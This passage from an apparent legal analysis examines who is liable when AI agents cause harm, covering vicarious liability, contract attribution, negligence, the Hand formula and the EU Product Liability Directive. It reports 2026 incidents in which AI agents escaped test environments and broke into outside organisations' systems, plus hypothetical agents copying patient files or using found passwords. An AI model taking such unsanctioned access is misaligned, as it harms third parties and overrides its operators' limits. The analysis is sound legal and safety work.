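There is a good argument against applying the exception to AI developers at all. Morrisons did not create Skelton's character, and when he leaked the data he was "in effect a stranger" to his employer, a phrase quoted in *Morrison* from an older case. A developer does create its model's tendencies, even unintended ones, so a goal acquired in the company's own training is hard to describe as foreign to the company. The argument is weaker against the clinic, which bought the system ready-made. Yet the clinic looks more like the employer, because it gives the agent its work and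 decides whether to keep it. English law can hold two organisations vicariously liable for the same wrong, as it did when a religious institute and the bodies managing a school were both held liable for abuse by teachers, so a court would not necessarily have to choose between the developer and the clinic.

Weil himself would rather make developers strictly liable, which would avoid the question of whose goal the system was pursuing.

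### Contracts and statements

Attribution is much simpler in contract law because nobody has to show that the machine did anything wrong. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. In Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions.

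American agency law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. The law firm concludes that a company cannot claim its software went off on a frolic of its own. This argument is persuasive for contracts but less so for torts. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is also using an instrument, but she is not normally liable for the crash unless she was careless.

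Some agency concepts may still guide courts by analogy. Frankfurt Kurnit, another American law firm, expects customers to invoke apparent authority, arguing that a business that puts an AI agent on its website has led them to believe the agent is authorised to speak for it. A company can also ratify a transaction it never authorised by knowingly accepting the benefits. If an agent orders twice as much timber as its instructions allowed and the company uses the timber after discovering this, it will struggle to reject the bill.

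The best-known case about an AI's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the airline's bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and, as the Canadian law firm Lerners reports, called it "a remarkable submission".

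In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own negligence rather than treating the chatbot like an employee, though lawyers often cite the case as proof that companies answer for their AI. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Its reasoning depends on the airline's carelessness and on a customer who relied on what he read, so it would not obviously help a stranger whose server an agent had broken into. The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow academics, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially.

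### When the machine makes a bad bargain

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a company that wanted to escape automated contracts that had gone wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. A few days later, software run by another trader, B2C2, sold ether on the exchange for about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set 10 as a fallback price so that the software would keep running if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. Quoine cancelled all 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

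Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made them by mistake. That argument ordinarily requires the other side to have known about the mistake, but the two programs had no knowledge of their own, so the majority looked at what Boonen knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the relevant period ran from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, and whether he had been trying to take advantage of that. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that they found he lacked the necessary knowledge. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

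B2C2's software was deterministic, so Boonen had chosen the price. Nobody chose the conduct of the wholesaler's agent in that way. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His approach could work for less predictable systems because it does not depend on finding a person who made the decision.

UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model commercial legislation, has since offered countries rules for such cases in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2024. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action the system's action was, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that nobody can deny attribution solely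 because the outcome was unexpected.

This could be harsh on a company whose agent makes an absurd purchase, so Article 8 deals separately with unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose a firm that buys 40 office chairs every year uses an agent that orders 4,000. The order still counts as the firm's, but a supplier that has dealt with the firm for a decade may be unable to enforce it. A new supplier with no reason to suspect an error probably can. Who bears the loss therefore depends on what each side could have noticed, and there is no need to determine what the agent was trying to do.

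All of this works because the parties have chosen to deal with each other. The Model Law covers forming and performing contracts, so it does not help Hugging Face, which never agreed to trade with OpenAI's agents, or a patient who has no contract with the developer of the clinic's system.

### When the vendor is the agent

Responsibility may also extend to the company that sells the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in California, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants. He says the software led many employers to reject him, but he did not sue the employers. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed part of their hiring to it.

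The "agent" here is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, so the ruling does not make software a legal agent. The case matters because a business cannot necessarily avoid liability by pointing out that its customer made the final decision. In May 2025 the judge also allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Dickinson Wright, writing in November 2026, still described *Mobley* as a case that the court had allowed to go forward. This means the theory is legally possible, but Mobley would still have to prove that Workday discriminated. The reasoning also rests on the wording of discrimination statutes and on employers' delegation of hiring, so it is an uncertain guide to cases where an AI agent breaks into a computer.

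### California's rule against blaming the AI

AB 316, the California law that LASST cites against OpenAI, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a claim. If a patient in California sued the clinic for negligence, the clinic could not argue that the agent had decided by itself to copy her files. But she would still have to prove that the clinic had been careless. The clinic could reply that it had no reason to expect such behaviour, that something else had caused her loss, or that the developer was more to blame. AB 316 also does not treat the agent's act as the clinic's own, as vicarious liability would.

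The defence that AB 316 forbids may be hard to separate from those it permits. Defendants in negligence cases sometimes argue that someone else's independent decision broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the harm. AB 316 seems designed to stop them from treating the AI as that someone else. Yet a company may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which is close to arguing that the agent did it by itself. Courts will have to decide how much of the forbidden defence companies can still raise as an argument about predictability.

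### What a contract can shift, and onto whom

Companies can settle some questions of liability among themselves by contract. Vendors try to cap their liability, disclaim responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes and require the customer to keep a human involved. Customers with enough bargaining power ask the vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. Dickinson Wright describes one major provider whose updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

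Such terms bind only those who agree to them, so they cannot take away an outside victim's claim. Suppose the clinic's contract caps the developer's liability at $50,000, and a court finds both companies liable to the patients for $1 million. The cap does not reduce what the patients can recover from either company. But when the companies later divide the damages between themselves, the clinic may be unable to recover more than $50,000 from the developer. If the clinic has also promised to indemnify the developer, it could have to pay everything. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that these allocations do not bind regulators either, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the system in practice.

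The terms can still hurt victims indirectly. If the patients can prove a case only against the clinic, the contract may leave a small business bearing losses that a much richer developer was better placed to prevent. If the clinic and its insurer cannot cover those losses, the patients will not receive the full compensation they are legally owed.

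## When is the company negligent?

If an AI agent harms someone who has no contract with the company behind it, that person will usually have to prove that the company was careless. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. The claimant would then have to prove negligence, which means showing that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm. If nobody ordered what the agent did, the company will usually argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

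### Duty

In the United States, judges decide whether a duty exists, and *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes their disagreement about the role of foreseeability in that decision. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin ignore foreseeability when deciding duty and leave it to the jury. Judges in most other states still consider it, and many ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular claimant's injury. A developer there could therefore win before a jury hears any evidence by persuading the judge that its agent's behaviour was too strange to foresee.

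Abungu wants judges in those states to accept in general that autonomous agents may physically injure people through malfunction, misuse or a conflict between the agent's goals and human intentions. He argues that developers should not benefit from their systems' unpredictability, because they chose, for better performance, to build systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. The argument is strongest for things a developer can easily change, such as how closely it supervises an agent, and weaker for the opacity of the model itself, since Abungu acknowledges that researchers are still far from explaining how large models work. He also limits his proposal to personal injury, so it would not help a company whose servers an agent had broken into.

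A company's place in the supply chain matters more in English law. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a company selling a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors which radiologists would struggle to notice. But the Taskforce considers the developer of a general-purpose model unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that were insufficiently tested. This protects a developer whose customer uses its model in an unusual way, but it offers much less protection to a developer running its own agents, as OpenAI was in July, because that developer chose the use.

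### The exact act, or an act of that kind?

A person can be negligent without having foreseen the exact harm. Abungu explains why with a borrowed example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

When courts later decide whether the carelessness was a close enough cause of the harm, they look more closely at what actually happened. The injury must be of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can still fail if the injury was of an unexpected type, came about through a bizarre chain of events or happened to someone nobody would have thought was in danger. The House of Lords was generous to the claimant in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy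 knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children played, so the boy won.

The outcome can depend on how generally a court describes the event. Suppose the carrier sues the wholesaler whose agent logged into the carrier's system. The carrier will say that an agent with access to passwords used one without permission. The wholesaler will say that the agent searched years of old emails for one employee's password because a web page was down. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first makes the event sound foreseeable. According to Abungu, Weil thinks courts should hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

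Yavar Bathaee, another legal writer whom Abungu discusses, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if even its builders cannot. But a company can know that its system behaves unpredictably without knowing what it will do next, just as someone who lends a car to a reckless teenager can foresee that he might crash without knowing where or when.

### What the UK Taskforce decided

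The Taskforce published its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026, two days before the first of the actions that Hugging Face later recorded. The statement, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding, but a leading judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce, and Whittaker notes that courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. English judges have few decisions on AI to guide them, so many will probably start with this statement.

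Under the test that Pinsent Masons quotes, liability for autonomous acts is "highly likely" unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" help claimants for the reasons above. A court would also consider what the system could do, how much autonomy it had and how closely the company supervised it or should have done.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that a knife maker is generally not liable when a buyer stabs someone, even though it knows some buyers may do so, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) leans against accepting the same argument from a developer about its AI agent's decision, partly because there may be nobody else whom the law can hold responsible.

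The Taskforce compares an AI company to a knife maker, which is generally not negligent when other people misuse its knives. It makes exceptions for obviously dangerous systems and for companies that could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the company to be negligent. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of a powerful AI model could do far more widespread damage.

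The Taskforce also expects courts to reduce damages for contributory negligence, meaning the victim's own carelessness, particularly if the victim was using the AI commercially. Its examples include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. If a court values a firm's loss at £1 million and finds the firm 20 percent to blame, the firm receives £800,000. The defence never removes liability entirely. It is harder to use against victims who were not using the AI, since they had no instructions to follow, although a developer could still argue that a company its agent hacked had neglected its own security.

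The Taskforce thinks that greater autonomy makes the developer more likely to be liable, yet A&O Shearman reports that it also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. Its statement is therefore most useful for agents whose misbehaviour resembles something people have already seen.

### How much care is enough?

Even a company that could foresee the harm is liable only if a reasonable company would have done more to prevent it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who was supposed to look after it was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

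B < P × L

Suppose a developer tests how well its agents can hack. For $300,000 a year, it could have staff watch the tests and cut the connection if an agent tries to leave the test environment. An agent that escaped would do about $20 million of damage. Nothing like this has ever happened, and the developer reasonably puts the chance at 1 percent a year. Then an agent escapes from a rival's tests and breaks into another company. The developer's own tests are no more dangerous than before, but a reasonable developer would now estimate the chance at, say, 5 percent.

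| | Before the rival's incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Expected loss (P × L) | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of monitoring (B) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Is it negligent to go without? | No | Yes |

With these figures, the answer changes once the estimated probability passes 1.5 percent. Monitoring will not catch every escape, so strictly a court should count only the losses that monitoring would prevent. If monitoring stopped 60 percent of escapes, it would be worth $120,000 a year before the rival's incident and $600,000 a year after it, and the answers in the table would stay the same.

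Some precautions are so cheap that they are worth taking even when an escape is very unlikely. Suppose an escape has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would cause $20 million in losses. If clear instructions telling the agents which systems are off limits cost $5,000 to write and prevent half of all escapes, they reduce expected losses by $10,000, which is twice their cost. A claimant's lawyer will therefore look for the cheapest precaution that the developer skipped.

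Juries rarely do calculations like these, and Hand later admitted that the quantities could seldom be measured. The formula is more useful for showing what each side has to argue about.

### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

Claimants now have much better evidence that agents can gain access to outsiders' systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. The Indian Express reports that Meta has also said one of its models hacked another company during a test.

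The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the agents in one of its tests access to the live internet. In 10 of the 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm from them.

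About one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's review led to a break-in, whereas about one in 12 in AISI's review involved unsanctioned action of some kind. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and a mistake in some of its prompts made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The relevant probability is for the whole testing programme. At Anthropic's rate, a company that runs 141,000 such tests should expect a few break-ins, even though a developer might cite that rate to show how rare these events are.

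Courts judge foreseeability by what a company knew or should have known at the time. Anthropic discovered its April incident only in July and can argue that nobody in the industry had yet reported anything similar. OpenAI will find it harder to argue this about the events of July, because its agents had been leaving their test environments since May. AISI's agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI's first public account. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This means its estimate of P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, was out of date.

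In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Calo says that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but that companies sued over later incidents could not. He says proving that someone could have anticipated such an event "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

This evidence is strongest against companies that test hacking ability. It is much weaker evidence that a clinic should have expected its appointment agent to copy patients' files, and AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But Axios describes one case from ordinary use in Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A few more cases like that would make it much harder for deployers to say they had no warning.

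Anthropic's explanation of its incidents may also help claimants. Anthropic says they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. Operational failures are the sort of thing negligence law deals with. Anthropic adds that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its model off the internet. These are ordinary precautions, and writing clearer instructions takes almost no effort.

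### Proving the case

There is no settled standard of care for testing or running agents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that the question is "all a bit unwritten" because no AI agent had broken out and hacked other people before. He said some people favour strict liability, while others would ask whether the company was careless or the event was an unavoidable accident. Judges and juries could draw on existing standards of care in product design. In *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the Taskforce's draft, Bristows expects English courts to examine a developer's data, testing and guardrails, and whether anyone should have used AI for the task.

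Defendants will point to what other companies do. AISI, for example, describes its settings as common practice in tests of advanced models. Such evidence is useful but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for failing to carry working radios, even though most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

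The victim may not know that she has a claim. When Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Most of the evidence about what went wrong is in the developer's logs, which the victim can obtain through a lawsuit only if she already has enough information to start one.

Causation may be easier to prove than the opacity of AI suggests. The claimant does not need to explain why the model acted as it did if she can show that a particular precaution would have stopped it. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, which is close to what a claimant would need to show. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining its software. The Taskforce suggests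 that English judges could also draw inferences against a company whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty.

Several companies may share the blame. Anthropic's three incidents occurred in tests involving Irregular, an outside firm, and Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between them. Meta says a misconfiguration by Irregular caused its own incident. Irregular did not respond to a request for comment. A victim can sue both the developer and the tester and let them argue about who owes what share, but she may have to pay for a longer and more complicated case. Patients in England sometimes have an easier route. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust would then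 have to seek a contribution from the developer.

### Losses that negligence law may not cover

In negligence cases, courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but they are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power to an English factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on other metal the factory could have processed during the power cut. American courts often apply a similar rule. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to compensate local businesses for income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away.

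Much of what a company loses when an agent breaks into its computers is of this kind, including investigators' fees, days offline and lost customers. The company may have a stronger claim if the agent destroyed something, although it can be hard to persuade a court that corrupted data is damaged property. Courts make exceptions where the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as an accountant might, but OpenAI made no such commitment to Hugging Face. Section 502 of California's Penal Code lets the owner of a computer claim the cost of checking it after an intrusion, but the owner would have the same difficulty as LASST in proving knowledge.

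## Can an AI system that does the unexpected be a defective product?

Under product liability law in Europe and much of the United States, a patient injured by a defect in a pacemaker can usually recover damages from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. If the same law covered AI agents, a person harmed by one could show that it was defective instead of proving what the company should have foreseen. The European Union's product liability rules now expressly cover software, while American courts are still deciding case by case whether theirs do.

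### How the EU directive treats software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. A directive requires member states to change their laws, so a victim in Munich will sue under a German statute based on it. Member states generally may not give victims either more or less protection than the directive does.

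Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, give AI systems as an example and treat their developers as manufacturers. Cloud services count too, which matters because many AI agents run on the developer's computers. Information does not count, so a reader who falls ill after following a recipe in an e-book has no claim under these rules. It is somewhat unclear whether the rules cover a chatbot's bad advice, because a chatbot is software but its advice looks like information. There is less doubt about an agent that deletes someone's files, because the software itself does the damage.

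The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist gives away the code for an agent and a company builds it into a commercial product, a victim can sue the company but not the hobbyist.

Liability falls mainly on those who make and supply the product. When the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If one company sells an agent that contains another company's defective model, the victim can recover her whole loss from either company, and neither can limit what it owes her by contract. A clinic that only uses an agent to sort appointment requests is not its manufacturer, so it is not liable under the directive. But the clinic could become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the agent and then putting the new version to use.

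### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, regardless of the particular customer's expectations. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it met cybersecurity requirements. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, so a developer gains little by listing every unexpected action its agent might take.

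Under Article 7, courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. The reason, according to Recital 32, is that people may legitimately expect makers to design software that avoids hazardous behaviour. A maker whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for the resulting harm.

The directive probably does not make developers liable every time an agent does something unexpected and harmful. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles but does not treat them as binding, and Article 7 lists the ability to learn as one circumstance among several. The claimant still has to show that the agent was less safe than the public could expect. But Recital 32 should help her, because it undermines the most natural defence, that the developer never designed the agent to do such a thing.

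The recital mainly concerns products that change after release. Many AI models do not change, because the developer fixes their internal settings beforehand, but they still behave in ways people do not expect. If the clinic's agent learned during training to collect information, a patient can argue more simply that it was already unsafe when the developer sold it.

It is less clear how much safety the public may expect from an agent. A court could compare it with a human assistant, with rival agents or with the maker's advertising, and the directive does not specify which comparison to use. An agent might lose files less often than human assistants do but occasionally wipe an entire archive, which no competent assistant would do. Many judges would probably call that agent defective even if it were safer on average.

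The directive helps victims when an outsider hijacks the agent. If the agent was unreasonably easy to hijack, the maker's liability is not reduced because a criminal exploited the weakness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of negligence is much better for developers in that situation.

### Proving the defect

Suppose Elena pays for an agent that organises the photos on her home computer. She asks it to remove duplicates, and it deletes eleven years of family pictures. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but the developer holds nearly all the technical evidence.

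Once Elena has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the instruction she gave and the empty folders, she can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. The developer may have to compile documents that do not yet exist. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This could help when the company that sold the agent knows little about the model inside it.

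The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent did not meet mandatory safety requirements that exist to prevent this kind of damage. Lacking a legally required means of logging what it did would count.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and an agent that deletes everything when its user asks it to remove duplicates seems fairly similar.

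Once Elena has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

A further presumption applies to technically complex cases. If Elena would face "excessive difficulties" in proving her case even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. This helps most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of certainty. It may add little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that her account is more probable than not. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive", though the directive may not permit this. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

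### The developer's defences

The defence most likely to matter for AI is the state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. A developer will argue that nobody can yet read a model's tendencies from the billions of numbers inside it. The claimant will reply that testers could have found the problem by watching what the agent did, and that after the incidents of 2026 everyone knew to look for it. As in negligence, whether the defence succeeds may depend on how specifically the court describes what went wrong.

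Discoveries made after release can also count against the developer. Under the directive, a company that can still update its agent remains in control of it, and recital 52 refers to the state of knowledge during the whole period of control.

This defence is in tension with recital 32, under which a developer that builds an agent capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for that behaviour. Under the defence, the developer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect. A court could reconcile the two by treating the agent's unpredictability as the defect, since the developer would have known about it from the start.

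Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Elena's claim over the same agent might therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If an update in March makes a safe agent dangerous, the developer is liable for what the agent does in April. The court may reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install a safety update.

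### Three accidents

**An agent destroys private files.** Any individual who suffers damage covered by the directive can claim compensation, even if they never bought or used the agent. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Elena can therefore recover the cost of having a specialist restore her photographs. If she had a backup that cost nothing to use, she has probably suffered no material loss, and whether she is compensated for her distress depends on national law.

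Elena would have no claim for the photographs if she also used them in her work as a freelance designer, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. The rule for physical property is less strict. If a household robot smashed a laptop she used for both work and leisure, she could claim for the laptop but not for the work files on it.

If an agent breaks into a company, the company has no claim under the directive, however defective the agent was, because only natural persons can claim for their own damage. Even an individual could not recover purely financial losses, such as those of a sole trader who loses customers. The company's customers would have a better chance of claiming if the agent had destroyed private data they stored there. But Hugging Face reported only that agents had opened five customer datasets in July, so it is hard to see who could have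 sued over that intrusion even if the directive had already applied.

Suppose the clinic's agent posts a patient's HIV status on a public web page. The privacy infringement alone does not give her a claim under the directive. The rule on data does not help her either, because the agent leaked her record but did not destroy it. She might have a claim if the exposure caused a psychological illness that a doctor certified, because that counts as personal injury. She would also have one if the agent had altered her record and this had led a doctor to give her a drug that harmed her. For the exposure itself, she would have to use data-protection law, which has its own rules on compensation.

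Discrimination is outside the directive in the same way. If biased software rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she has suffered a serious wrong and may have lost a salary, but neither is enough for a claim under the directive. She would have to use equality law.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. This partly protects people who do not realise at first that an AI agent was involved. Most claims still expire ten years after the product went on the market.

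### A model that nobody sold

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence could matter for the July intrusion, most of which was driven by an unreleased research model. "Putting into service" means the first use of an unmarketed product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that makes a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A developer whose Dublin office uses an unreleased agent to write commercial software may therefore have put it into service.

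An agent that escapes from a test is a harder case. The developer will argue that testing comes before use. If the model was running on American servers, the developer will add that nobody used it in the EU, even if it wiped a computer in Paris. Both arguments seem strong, and together they probably leave most research models outside the directive. This is a significant gap, because developers sometimes test unreleased models with weaker safeguards than their commercial products have.

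### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Its original wording was "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules continued only for products marketed before that date, so neither set of rules covered the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

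An agent released in October 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if it is substantially modified after the new rules start to apply, the law treats it as a new product. Both an update and an AI system's own continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. For instance, if an update in 2027 let an email assistant control its users' household appliances, the developer would probably come under the new rules. A small repair to the software would not bring the developer under them.

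Member states had to pass their own laws by the same date, and many were late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith, and Germany published its act on 27 October. The Swedish government proposed that its law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland expected to meet the deadline but had not yet published a draft.

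A directive does not directly create duties for private companies, so a country's delay in implementing it matters to victims. Until the country passes its law, a claimant there can only ask judges to interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, or try to sue the state for the delay.

The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, although Northern Ireland must implement it under post-Brexit arrangements. On 8 October the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under British law as well. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects the Commission's final report in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

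### The law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It covered claims under national fault-based rules, such as negligence. Both businesses and individuals could have used it, and it would have applied to any harm that national law compensated, which in many countries includes discrimination and breaches of privacy.

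The proposal would have given courts two main powers. They could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, sometimes before the victim sued, and presumed that a company which refused had broken its duty of care. They could also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did or failed to do. Suppose a company proved that a developer had ignored a legal duty to monitor its agent, which then broke into the company's network. The court could have presumed that the lack of monitoring led to the agent's behaviour, unless the developer showed otherwise. But the company would still have had to prove fault first, so the proposal would have made negligence claims easier without introducing strict liability.

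The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, links the withdrawal to worries about over-regulation and the American turn toward deregulation. He wrote in March 2026 that liability remained largely a matter for national law, and no equivalent EU law had replaced the proposal by then. The Product Liability Directive contains similar rules on disclosure and causation, but the company in Lyon cannot use them.

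### American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges developed it for physical things. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary, defines a product as tangible personal property but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product but suggested that software might be.

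*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied a similar distinction to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She argued that the app was defectively designed, and the company answered that software could not be a product. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". FIRE's page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that she was also "not prepared to hold", at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises her reasoning as cursory.

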